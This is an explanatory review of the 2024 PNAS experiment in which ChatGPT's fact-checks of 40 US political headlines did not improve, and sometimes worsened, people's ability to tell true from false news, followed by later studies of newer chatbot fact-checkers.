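# AI fact-checks and people's ability to tell true headlines from false: the ChatGPT experiment published in PNAS in 2024

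## Why ChatGPT was tested as a fact-checker, and how the 2023 experiment worked

A fact-check is a short text that gives a verdict on a claim (true, false or something in between) and the reasons for it. Newspapers write them, as do specialist organisations such as the American outlet PolitiFact, which rates politicians' statements and viral posts on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Experiments in several countries have found that people believe a false claim less after reading a fact-check of it.

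Professional fact-checkers work too slowly to cover social media. According to Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, a professional may need several hours or even days to check a single claim. The PolitiFact archive they used holds 21,152 fact-checks from 2007 to 2022, or roughly four a day.

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, seemed to offer a way around the fact-checking bottleneck. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to write answers to prompts, and it can give a verdict with reasons on almost any claim within seconds. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, published in the journal PNAS that December, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested how these verdicts affect what people believe, which is a separate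 question from whether the verdicts are right. They showed political headlines to US adults, some with ChatGPT's fact-checks and some without. On average, the fact-checks did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false, and in certain cases they made people worse.

### Early tests of ChatGPT's accuracy

The first accuracy figures were encouraging. In April 2023, Emma Hoes, Sacha Altay and Juan Bermeo reported that ChatGPT had correctly judged 72% of about 12,000 political claims from PolitiFact. But accuracy varied widely by rating when Quelle and Bovet tested 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each rating. They counted a verdict as right if it fell on the correct half of the rating scale. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, got 92% of the "Pants on Fire" claims right and 82% of the "False" ones, but only 49% of the "True" ones and 36% of the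 "Half True" ones. It placed 58% of all claims on the false side, when only half belonged there. Letting the model search Google raised its score on "True" claims to 68%.

ChatGPT did worse in other tests. Editing Research (2024) describes one in which researchers gave it 4,770 claims from fact-checking websites, each with six different prompts, and found it not much more accurate than random guessing. *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* (Abels, 2023) reports that when PolitiFact's reporters tried 40 of their claims on a free account, ChatGPT matched PolitiFact's rating half the time. It sometimes gave different ratings when asked the same question twice. Its training data also ended in September 2021, so it had no record of anything later.

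All of these tests used claims that professionals had already checked, and Quelle and Bovet warn that the published fact-checks may be in the training data. A model that repeats PolitiFact's verdict from memory would score well on these tests but might fail on a new claim. DeVerna and colleagues give ChatGPT's popularity and promising results in accuracy tests as reasons for choosing it. They cite three such tests, by Hoes and colleagues, Quelle and Bovet, and Elizaveta Kuznetsova and colleagues. All three came out after the experiment's main data collection in March 2023, so they are better read as context for the experiment than as reasons for it.

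### Measuring whether a fact-check helps

DeVerna and colleagues scored participants on discernment:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

A reader who believes 12 of 20 true headlines (60%) and 6 of 20 false ones (30%) has a discernment score of 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points. A perfect judge would score 100, and someone who believes every headline or none would score 0. For sharing, the formula is the same but uses the headlines a reader is willing to share instead of those they believe.

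Counting only the false headlines people believe can make general suspicion look like better judgment. Suppose a warning makes a reader suspicious of all news, so that the reader now believes 6 of 20 true headlines instead of 12, and none of 20 false ones instead of 6. A study that looked only at false headlines would report a success, because belief in them fell from 30% to zero. But discernment, the percentage of true headlines believed minus the percentage of false ones, is still 30 points. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, therefore recommend a design that measures how well people tell true content from false.

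People already lean towards doubting news. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled experiments from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. This skepticism bias, as Pfänder and Altay call it, was small, at 0.32 standard deviations. It was larger in studies that showed headlines with a picture and an opening sentence rather than alone, and smaller in studies that used yes-or-no answers rather than four-point scales. DeVerna and colleagues did both. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to raise acceptance of true news than to lower acceptance of false news. If so, a fact-checker's ability to confirm true stories matters at least as much as its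 ability to catch false ones.

### The participants, the headlines and the four conditions

The survey company Qualtrics recruited the 2,159 participants, using quotas to match the US population on gender, age, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 actual headlines about US politics in random order, laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true and half false, and within each half ten favoured Democrats and ten favoured Republicans. The researchers picked them from a pool of 317 stories after a pretest, so that the set would also be balanced on traits such as how familiar and believable people found the stories.

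The true headlines came from mainstream outlets, including CNN, the *New York Times* and Fox News. A typical one was "Ex-NYPD officer sentenced to record 10 years for Jan. 6 riot". The false ones came from the fact-checking site Snopes. Many began as satire, such as "Trump Orders Americans To Stop Eating Chinese Food" and "Trump Is Suing His Grandchildren For Violating NDA's He Made Them Sign As Infants". Others, like "Special Forces Arrest Deep State Dr. Anthony Fauci", circulated among conspiracy theorists.

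Participants answered one yes-or-no question per headline. The belief group said whether they believed the claim to be true, and the sharing group said whether they would consider sharing the story online. The researchers kept the two apart because a question about accuracy sets people thinking about accuracy, and that alone can change what they are willing to share. Each group had four conditions:

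| Condition | What participants saw | Belief group | Sharing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Headlines only | 241 | 267 |
| Forced | ChatGPT's fact-check under every headline | 247 | 269 |
| Optional | A button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check | 261 | 263 |
| Human fact-check | An accurate fact-check written by people | 300 | 311 |

The researchers added the human fact-check condition in 2024, at the request of the journal's reviewers. Each human fact-check opens with "The above claim is True" or "The above claim is False", then describes the publisher's reputation, and ends with one or two supporting details. The researchers took the fact-checks for the false headlines from an earlier study of misinformation. That study had not covered the true headlines, so one of the researchers read each of those articles and wrote a fact-check for it.

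Participants in the forced and optional conditions knew that the fact-checks came from ChatGPT. The survey included a short introduction to the chatbot, with a caution that it "is not perfect and may not always provide accurate information". In the human fact-check condition, the instructions mentioned only "fact-checking information" and did not identify who had written it, so the AI and human fact-checks differed in labelling as well as content.

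One more headline, "The Color of the Sky is Yellow", served as an attention check. Participants had been told in advance to answer "Yes" to it. In every group with a usable record, more than half failed the check. The researchers dropped them, leaving the 2,159 participants who passed.

### What ChatGPT made of the headlines

The researchers generated ChatGPT's fact-checks through OpenAI's public website on the afternoon and evening of January 25, 2023. They worded the prompt conversationally to imitate an ordinary user. It began "I saw something today that claimed", continued with the headline and any opening sentence, and ended with "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" They asked about each headline once and saved the answer. They did not tell ChatGPT the headline's source, which participants could see.

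ChatGPT replied in paragraphs, so three of the authors independently labelled each reply's verdict on the headline as "true", "unsure" or "false", and the paper used the majority label. The three labellers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

By these labels, ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other 2. Of the 20 true headlines, it called 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about 13. DeVerna and colleagues describe this as accurate fact-checking of false content. That is fair, but a program that answered "false" every time would have scored 20 out of 20 on the false headlines. ChatGPT's discernment score was only 15 points, because it called 15% of the true headlines true and none of the false ones.

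ChatGPT's three "true" verdicts are not very impressive either, and all went to headlines that favoured Democrats. One headline was a question about whether there is such a thing as a Joe Biden superfan, and another was about the obstacles the attorney general would face in prosecuting Donald Trump. None of the ten true headlines that favoured Republicans got a "true" verdict, though with numbers this small that could easily be chance.

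On the headline "Trump Threatens To Sue Founding Fathers", ChatGPT answered that the founders are dead and that nobody can sue them. On a true story about an ex-police officer's prison sentence, it wrote that this was possible but that it had no information on whether it had happened, and the coders labelled this answer "unsure". When ChatGPT wrongly called a headline false, it had mostly treated its own lack of information as evidence against the headline. For example, "Trump pledges to pardon some Jan. 6 Capitol riot defendants" dates from September 2, 2022, but ChatGPT replied that as of its 2021 knowledge cutoff Trump had made no recent public statements about such pardons. On a headline about Digital World Acquisition Corp, which was then planning to merge with Trump's media firm, it wrote that it was not aware of any such company and that Trump was not involved in any media company.

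The difference between an "unsure" answer and a "false" one could be small. When ChatGPT wrote that it was "not aware" of a ruling that Senator Lindsey Graham must testify in Georgia, the coders marked the answer "unsure". They marked the pardon answer "false", although it was based on much the same lack of knowledge.

DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the age of the headlines may explain ChatGPT's lopsided record. News is often about events missing from a model's training data, so the model has little basis for judging it, which they call the "breaking news problem". The publication dates fit this explanation. All 20 true headlines appeared between August 16 and September 3, 2022, about a year after ChatGPT's training data ended. The false headlines that the researchers could date ran from June 2019 to April 2022, and most appeared before the cutoff. Full Fact, a British fact-checking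 organisation, found that newer chatbots were still unreliable on breaking news.

Novelty probably accounts for much of the uncertainty about true headlines, but it does less to explain the success with false ones. Four of the dated false headlines appeared after September 2021, including the one about Fauci's arrest, and ChatGPT still called all four false, on the ground that such things are illegal, baseless or would have been all over the news. It was judging plausibility. Satire about a president who makes his staff eat documents is implausible whatever its date. An ordinary true story is plausible, but that was only enough for ChatGPT to answer "it is possible". Quelle and Bovet give another reason for caution about the novelty explanation, since they found the same lean towards "false" in PolitiFact claims going back to 2007, and no sudden fall in accuracy after the training cutoff.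 The 40 headlines can't separate the two explanations, because the true ones are both newer and more mundane than the false ones. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that the small set makes the cause hard to determine.

In 2024 the researchers tested whether a better prompt could have fixed this. They gave GPT-3.5 the same headlines again in three ways, this time through OpenAI's programming interface (API). The January 2023 version was no longer available, so the results are only roughly comparable with those from the original run.

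| Prompt | Verdicts on 20 true headlines (true / unsure / false) | Verdicts on 20 false headlines (true / unsure / false) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, website, 2023 | 3 / 13 / 4 | 0 / 2 / 18 |
| Original, API, 2024 | 1 / 19 / 0 | 0 / 12 / 8 |
| "True" or "False" only | 7 / 0 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 18 |
| "True" or "False" with reasons | 8 / 0 / 12 | 2 / 0 / 18 |

The original wording now produced no wrong verdicts, but only because the model was unsure about 31 of the 40 headlines. When the researchers ruled out "unsure" as an answer, the model called 13 of the 20 true headlines false, and also asking for reasons corrected only one of those errors. Participants reading those fact-checks would have seen a firm verdict on every headline, and most of the verdicts on true headlines would have been wrong.

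## What the experiment found, and what it could not show

The paper had three titles in sixteen months. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues first reported the experiment in an August 2023 preprint, *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking*, with 1,548 participants and no human fact-checks. That December, they narrowed the title's claim from AI in general to large language models, renaming the paper *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model can decrease news discernment*. They then added the human fact-check condition, and PNAS published the paper on December 4, 2024, with "headline discernment" in the title instead of "news discernment".

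The later titles are more careful, but "can decrease" is still easy to misread. DeVerna and colleagues found no significant decrease in discernment overall, and the phrase is based on exploratory analyses of particular kinds of headline. Press coverage sometimes omitted this distinction. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, wrote that participants who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks "showed reduced discernment compared to the control group".

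### No significant effect on average

The researchers preregistered their main test, publicly recording their analysis and predictions before collecting the data. They compared average discernment in the forced and optional conditions with that in the control group. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) in brackets.

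| Group | Forced minus control | Optional minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | −4.50 (−10.04 to 0.90) | −0.27 (−5.52 to 5.03) |
| Sharing | −0.43 (−3.93 to 3.05) | −0.67 (−4.18 to 2.92) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The largest, 4.50 points in the forced condition, has a P value of 0.45 in the 2023 preprints after correction for multiple comparisons, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. These results went against the predictions in the preregistration.

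The forced result for belief is still informative because its interval, from a loss of 10 points to a gain of less than 1, almost rules out a useful benefit. The data fit either no effect or real harm. For comparison, discernment in the control group was about 39 points. The optional result is less informative, since a gain or a loss of 5 points would fit it equally well.

### Headlines that ChatGPT got wrong or was unsure about

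Opposite effects can cancel out and leave an average near zero, so the researchers ran what they call an exploratory analysis. They sorted the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict and compared the forced condition with the control group again.

Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.75 points (interval −18.67 to −6.89). Belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points (1.69 to 16.35). In the sharing group, willingness to share rose by 11.09 points for true headlines that ChatGPT had called true and by 9.77 points for false headlines that it was unsure about. The last result narrowly missed significance in the 2023 preprints (P = 0.051).

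Part of the rise in sharing applied to both true and false headlines. Participants in the forced condition were willing to share about 5 percentage points more of each, so their discernment hardly changed. This general rise was not statistically significant either.

ChatGPT labeled only four true headlines false and was unsure about only two false ones. The four true headlines were for stories about the January 6 pardons and the Trump Media merger, a *New Yorker* piece called "The Dangers of Trump-Prosecution Syndrome", and a report that Trump had revived claims that Biden has dementia. The two false ones were satire, one about a "Blacks 4 Trump" group using blackface and the other about a Trump voter who wanted Taco Bell shut down. All six concern Trump or his supporters, so they are a narrow sample of the mistakes a chatbot might make.

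A calculation from the reported figures shows how much the six headlines matter. Each category counts towards discernment in proportion to its share of the 20 true or 20 false headlines:

4/20 × 12.75 + 2/20 × 9.12 = 3.46 points

That is about three quarters of the 4.50 points lost. The rest comes from small changes in the other 34 headlines. The paper's supplement includes a regression, adjusted for age and education, with estimates for all five categories. Weighting them in the same way accounts for the whole loss:

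| Headlines | Number | Change in belief (points) | Effect on discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| All | 40 | | −4.5 |

On these estimates, belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT judged correctly rose slightly instead of falling, which reduced participants' discernment as much as ChatGPT's errors on the four true headlines it misjudged. It would be strange for a correct fact-check to have this effect, and the evidence for it is poor.

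Whether the 2.9-point rise is significant depends on how the answers are counted. The 488 participants in the forced and control conditions gave 19,520 answers about belief, but answers about the same headline tend to resemble each other, as do answers by the same person, so they carry less information than 19,520 independent answers would. In the regression with clustered standard errors, which allow for this, the rise has a standard error of 3.0 and is far from significant (P = 0.34). In the follow-up tests of each category, its standard error is only 1.0 and it is significant, apparently because those tests treat every answer as independent. DeVerna and colleagues left this result out of the main text because it did not match their comparison of the raw averages.

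The two harmful effects are better supported, though the evidence for them is less direct than it looks. With clustering, the effect of ChatGPT's fact-checks on the four misjudged true headlines differs from their effect on the 18 correctly judged false ones by 14.9 points (P < 0.001). For the two "unsure" false headlines, the difference is 7.0 points (P = 0.004). These tests compare one category with another, and the researchers do not report a clustered test of whether the change within a category differs from zero.

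The fall in belief in true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly judged false is the more convincing of the two findings. The effect is large, its confidence interval is well away from zero, and it is what one would expect if people trust fact-checkers. DeVerna and colleagues link it to earlier research in which people saw AI as objective.

The effect of "unsure" verdicts is much less certain. Clustered standard errors are unreliable with only two headlines, and the software failed to produce some of them in the sharing regression. ChatGPT was also unsure about 13 true headlines, but belief in those rose by only 1.2 points, which is not significant. If readers generally took "it is possible" as a mild endorsement, belief in the 13 should have risen too. Something particular to the two satirical stories may explain the result. On the Taco Bell headline, for instance, ChatGPT wrote that a person with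 racist views might well want such a thing, which makes the story sound more plausible.

In the 2023 preprints, the researchers suggested that confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing views, might partly explain the effect. If so, the effect should be stronger for headlines that favour a reader's own party. They found no significant difference, but they could hardly have detected one with two headlines, both favourable to Democrats. In the later text, they instead note that their results conflict with earlier studies, in which people took uncertain fact-checks to mean "false" and did better on tasks when an LLM expressed doubt. They leave open which format works best.

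### Why the human fact-checks did better

Human fact-checks raised discernment for belief by 18.06 points over the control group, from about 39 to 57. They also raised discernment for sharing by 8.98 points, roughly doubling it. Both increases were statistically significant.

Almost all of the improvement came from true headlines. In the regressions, belief in true headlines rose by 17 points, while belief in false ones fell by 1. Willingness to share rose by 11 points for true headlines and by 2 for false ones. So even a fact-check that opened with "The above claim is False" and explained that the story came from a satire site made very little difference to whether people believed the headline.

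This helps explain why ChatGPT's fact-checks had so little benefit. Of its 21 correct verdicts, 18 were on false headlines, where accurate human fact-checks barely helped either. People benefited from being told that true headlines were true, but ChatGPT labeled only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true. This fits Pfänder and Altay's finding that people tend to doubt true news too much.

Even on those three headlines, belief rose by only an estimated 4.8 points, which was not significant and was far below the 17-point rise from human fact-checks across all true headlines. ChatGPT's wording may be part of the reason. For a headline about Biden warning in a speech that Trump-led extremism threatened American values, its fact-check began "It is possible that", and readers had to infer from several sentences of background that it broadly agreed with the headline. The human fact-check began "The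 above claim is True", called the *New York Times* reputable and trustworthy, and gave the date and place of the speech.

The experiment does not show that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI, because the two sets of fact-checks differed in more than their source. The human fact-checks were right about all 40 headlines, while ChatGPT was right about 21. The human fact-checks also stated their verdicts more plainly and vouched for the outlets behind the true stories.

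The human fact-checks sometimes gave little supporting detail. For the true headline about $3.9 billion in cancelled student debt, the human fact-check describes CNN as reliable and adds that financial problems in education have been a priority of the Biden administration, but it never confirms the cancellation. If that fact-check persuaded anyone, it was through the verdict and the name of the outlet, both of which a chatbot could also supply.

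Participants knew when ChatGPT had written the fact-checks, but they did not know who had written the others. It is uncertain how much this labelling matters. DeVerna and colleagues cite studies of advertising, health messages and other writing in which people thought less of a text when they knew that AI had produced it. But *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments, with 3,978 participants, in which fact-checks still improved discernment when the researchers described them as AI-assisted.

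The comparison with human fact-checks is also weaker because the researchers collected that data between March and June 2024, a year or more after the control data. They randomly assigned participants to the control group or one of the two ChatGPT conditions, but not to the human fact-check condition. By 2024 the headlines were older, the country was in a presidential election campaign, and some of the stories may have become more familiar.

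The survey company may also have recruited differently the second time. The researchers suggest this may be why, in the sharing group, 60% of people in the human fact-check condition failed the attention check, compared with 50% of the control group. In the belief group, the figures were 67% and 63%. The regressions adjust for age and education, but they can't adjust for attentiveness or for what people had learned in the meantime.

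The 18-point gain probably still reflects the fact-checks, because it is large and concentrated in true headlines, as one would expect. But the experiment can't separate the effect of a correct verdict from the effects of clear wording, a trusted outlet's name and the missing AI label. To test the effect of human authorship, the researchers would have had to give people the same text under different labels at the same time.

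### People who chose to see the fact-checks

In the optional condition, people were 29.47 points more likely to believe a false headline when they opened the fact-check than when they didn't, but only 1.50 points more likely to believe a true one. They were also more willing to share both kinds, by 34.06 points for true headlines and 37.61 for false ones.

For false headlines, the gap was almost the same whether ChatGPT had labeled the headline false (29.35 points) or given an unsure verdict (28.12 points). When ChatGPT had labeled a true headline false, people who opened the fact-check believed the headline 16.59 points less than those who did not.

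Participants chose which fact-checks to open, so these gaps do not measure the fact-checks' effects, as DeVerna and colleagues point out. The instructions invited participants to ask ChatGPT when they were unsure. For example, a reader might dismiss 15 absurd headlines at a glance and open fact-checks for 5 plausible but false ones. The reader might then believe 2 of those 5 after reading the fact-checks, when they would have believed 4 without help. Belief would be 40% for the headlines with an opened fact-check and zero for the rest, even though the fact-checks halved the number of false beliefs.

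Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a better test. If opening a fact-check raised belief in false headlines by 29 points, and participants opened even a third of them, the optional group should have believed about 10 points more of the false headlines than the control group did. The regression estimate of that difference is 0.5 points. For sharing, the optional group was slightly below the control group. Effects close to the size of the gaps would have shown up in these comparisons.

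The researchers suggest that people had often made up their minds before clicking and wanted to confirm their opinion or catch the AI in a mistake. DeVerna told Dolan that people may be ignoring accurate information about false headlines after choosing to see it.

Careless answering is another possibility. A participant who clicked "Yes" to every question would have opened every fact-check and claimed to believe and share every headline. They would also have passed the attention check, because its required answer was "Yes". Even a modest number of such participants would widen the gaps and make any fact-check look less effective than it is.

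In the optional condition, people who viewed AI more favourably were more willing to share headlines whose fact-checks they had opened, but the researchers found no such pattern for belief. In the forced condition, people who liked AI seemed to lose more belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had misjudged, though the difference was not significant after statistical correction. Neither attitudes towards AI nor party loyalty significantly changed the effect of ChatGPT's fact-checks on average discernment.

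### The limits of one chatbot and 40 headlines

DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. They tested one version of ChatGPT, with a prompt that may not resemble how people ask about news. Answering a survey also differs from scrolling through a feed, although they cite earlier work in which people's stated willingness to share news correlated with what they shared on Twitter. They warn that results from 40 political headlines may not apply to other news.

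The experiment also used equal numbers of true and false headlines. The researchers note that trustworthy content is far more common than misinformation, and call for studies of how that interacts with a model's accuracy. At the experiment's error rates, if ChatGPT checked 100 stories, 95 of them true, it would call 19 true stories false and catch 4 or 5 of the false ones. About four in five of its "false" verdicts would then be wrong. The exact figures are unreliable because the error rates come from only 20 headlines of each kind, but mistakes about true stories would clearly matter more in an ordinary feed than they did in the survey.

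In January 2025, DeVerna described the chatbot in the experiment as "a specific, now outdated, version of ChatGPT". Participants also saw only one fixed reply per headline and could not ask a follow-up question or request a source. DeVerna thought results might differ with other models or in more interactive settings.

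## Later experiments with people and newer chatbots

The ChatGPT of January 2023 had no access to the web, and it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines. Newer chatbots can look up recent news before they answer. Experiments with them help show which results came from using an outdated chatbot and which depend on how people treat fact-checks in general.

### Live chatbots with web search

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports the closest follow-up, with 705 US adults. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched American news published since January 2025. It opened each answer with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cited its sources. The researchers made a left-leaning version that drew on outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and a right-leaning version that drew on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. They instructed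 each version to write from the matching political viewpoint.

Each participant first rated eight recent political headlines, half of them true, on a 5-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". They then asked the chatbot about each headline, asking as many follow-up questions as they liked, and rated the headline again. In study 1, 412 people used one version for four headlines and the other for the remaining four. In study 2, 293 people picked one version and used it for all eight.

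The left-leaning version gave the right verdict about 90% of the time. The right-leaning version was right 85% to 91% of the time on false headlines and 80% to 86% on true ones. The table shows the average change in trust, in points on the 5-point scale.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
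| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts moved trust in the right direction for both kinds of headline, and wrong verdicts moved it in the wrong direction. Wrong verdicts had also done harm in 2023, on four headlines about Trump and his supporters, so the effect was not specific to those headlines. The 2023 fact-checks had no benefit on average, but fact-checks from a chatbot that was usually right did.

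He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results differ from those of DeVerna and colleagues. The older ChatGPT was a general-purpose chatbot that could not search the web and was not set up for fact-checking. The 2023 headlines varied widely in age, while all the newer ones dated from the six months before the experiment. And participants in 2023 saw a screenshot of one reply, while those in 2026 could hold a conversation with the chatbot. The first reason is probably the most important, because ChatGPT could hardly raise belief in true headlines when it called so few of them true. But because the experiments differ in all three ways, they can't show how much each difference matters.

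The rating scale may also matter. In 2023, even accurate human fact-checks barely lowered belief in false headlines. Participants who would have answered "no" anyway could not report stronger disbelief on a yes-or-no question, but on a 5-point scale they can move from mild to complete distrust.

The main weakness of the 2026 design is that no group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so each person's first rating is the only point of comparison. People may change an answer just because they are asked again, though that can't explain why trust in true headlines rose after a "True" verdict and fell after a "False" one. Some participants may also have followed the chatbot because they thought the researchers expected it, in which case the real effects are smaller than those measured.

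An ordinary chatbot might also be less accurate than this one. The researchers took the false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, chose 38% of the true ones from recently fact-checked articles, and told the chatbot to cite such sites where possible. So for many headlines, a professional fact-check was already online.

### How often a fact-checker has to be right

The figures from study 1 allow a rough estimate of how accurate a fact-checker must be before it does more good than harm. Let *p* be the share of its definite verdicts on true headlines that are right. If a right verdict adds 0.93 points of trust and a wrong one takes away 0.96, the fact-checker helps on average only when

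0.93*p* − 0.96(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.96/1.89 ≈ 51%

In 2023, ChatGPT gave definite verdicts on seven true headlines and got three right, or 43%. At that rate, the average definite verdict would lower trust in a true headline by 0.15 points. On false headlines, verdicts need to be right only about 37% of the time to do more good than harm on average, because wrong verdicts did less damage than on true headlines. All 18 of ChatGPT's definite verdicts on false headlines were right.

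This calculation applies changes in trust from live conversations in 2026 to a differently designed experiment from 2023, in which people read the verdicts as fixed text and then answered yes or no when asked whether they believed the headline. The headlines the newer chatbot got wrong may also have been unusual, for instance because the evidence was thin or ambiguous.

The calculation also leaves out the 13 true headlines on which ChatGPT was unsure. If "unsure" had the effect that "Unverifiable" had in study 1, ChatGPT's fact-checks would lower trust in the 20 true headlines by an average of 0.46 points. With the figures from study 2, they would raise it by an average of 0.08 points. So the overall effect of a chatbot that is often unsure depends mostly on how people interpret its uncertain answers.

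### Conflicting evidence on "unsure" verdicts

In 2023, ChatGPT's unsure answers raised belief in false headlines by about 9 percentage points and hardly changed belief in true ones. In 2026, "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines in both studies. They lowered trust in true headlines in study 1 and slightly raised it in study 2. He and colleagues note that some of these changes were not statistically significant.

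The 2023 result rests on only two headlines and may be due to chance, but a difference in wording could also explain why it conflicts with the 2026 result. ChatGPT's unsure replies often called a story possible, whereas the 2026 answer opened with the word "Unverifiable" and came from a chatbot that had just searched the news. A search that finds no confirmation of a dramatic political story gives people some reason to doubt it.

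In study 1, true headlines lost 0.63 points and false ones lost 0.49, so people became warier without getting better at telling the two apart. The results look much better in study 2, where true headlines gained slightly and false ones lost 0.66. Both studies used the same chatbot with the same instructions, so their disagreement about true headlines is a reason not to rely on either result for them.

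### Why people follow wrong verdicts

The tainted truth effect occurs when a mistaken warning makes people reject accurate information. Psychologists first studied it in eyewitness memory. People read an account of an event they had seen, then received a warning that the account was unreliable. Afterwards they were less likely to recognise details that the account had got right.

Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, looked for a similar effect in news. In three experiments with 1,313 participants, people relied on warning labels when deciding which headlines to trust, even when the labels were wrong. Horne and Nevo argue that following labels is a reasonable habit, because humans have written most of them until now and have mostly got them right, but that people also apply this habit to new sources of labels that may make more mistakes.

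If this is right, people should become more careful after a fact-checker has misled them a few times, but only if they find out that it did. Someone who dismisses a true story because of a wrong verdict has little reason to look into it again. General warnings may not help much either. The 2023 survey included one, and many participants still believed ChatGPT when it was wrong.

Chatbots may be harder to doubt than ordinary labels. In studies cited by He and colleagues, LLMs sounded certain even when wrong. A chatbot also gives reasons and links with its verdict, and these can make a mistake look well supported. Horne and Nevo conclude that choosing carefully what to label matters more than trying to label every false claim.

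### Party loyalty and the chatbot's name

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that many people on X, formerly Twitter, ask to check posts. Grok is built into the site, and Perplexity is an AI search service with an account there. In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from LLMs made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in earlier studies. This agrees with the 2026 trust ratings and is a clear change from the 2023 result.

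When the researchers disclosed that a fact-check came from Grok, however, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to it. Naming Perplexity caused no such split.

He and colleagues found much weaker effects of politics, even though they had made their chatbots partisan. In study 1, participants' trust in true headlines rose less when both the chatbot and the headline were far from their own politics. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived distance from their politics made no difference. The results probably differ because Grok has a public reputation, including as a chatbot that its makers set up to be "not woke". The chatbots in the trust experiments had no such reputation, and participants learned about their leanings mainly from a list of news outlets.

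Other evidence suggests that a chatbot's reputation matters. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. Those who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party changed their minds less. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans used a simulated social media site with posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Fact-check labels reduced their engagement with false posts, and labels attributed to AI worked especially well. Republicans may be willing to accept corrections from AI in general and still react to what they have heard about a particular chatbot.

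Politics also affects which chatbot people ask. When participants in study 2 could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The choice did them little harm in that study because both versions were usually right.

### Judging news after the chatbot is gone

These experiments all measured what people think of a headline just after reading a fact-check. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also learn to judge news on their own. They followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without help. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o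 with Google search, and the researchers had instructed it to persuade people of the right answer.

With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. When half the items are real, accuracy equals (100 + discernment)/2, so discernment rose by about 43 points. The accurate human fact-checks in the ChatGPT experiment raised discernment by 18 points. But Rani and colleagues had removed in advance the six items that their system misjudged, so their result applies to a chatbot that is almost always right.

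More worryingly, people's unassisted accuracy on new items, measured right after they used the chatbot, was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

The evidence that AI caused this decline is weak. The researchers recruited 105 people, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The remaining 67 each judged only four new items per session. The whole study used just 49 items, so a harder batch in week 4 could have lowered the scores.

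The study also had no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. By the third session, people may have been bored or tired after several long conversations about the news. If they had lost some of their ability to spot fakes, their accuracy at the start of each session should have fallen too. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the difference was not statistically significant (interval −15.3 to 1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence on the chatbot or mental fatigue explains part of the sharper drop after people used it.

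In *Althea* (2026), Churina, Jaidka and colleagues report a larger experiment with a control group. It used an AI fact-checking system they built, also called Althea. They randomly assigned 640 US adults to read Althea's verdicts with the evidence, explore the evidence with its guidance, or read unrelated news. They later recruited another 321 people, who checked claims by doing their own searches. The table shows the share of claims each group judged correctly right after the task, and the share of new claims they judged correctly about ten days later without Althea.

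| Group | Right after the task | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Althea's verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news (control) | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Own search (recruited later) | 73.2% | 77.1% |

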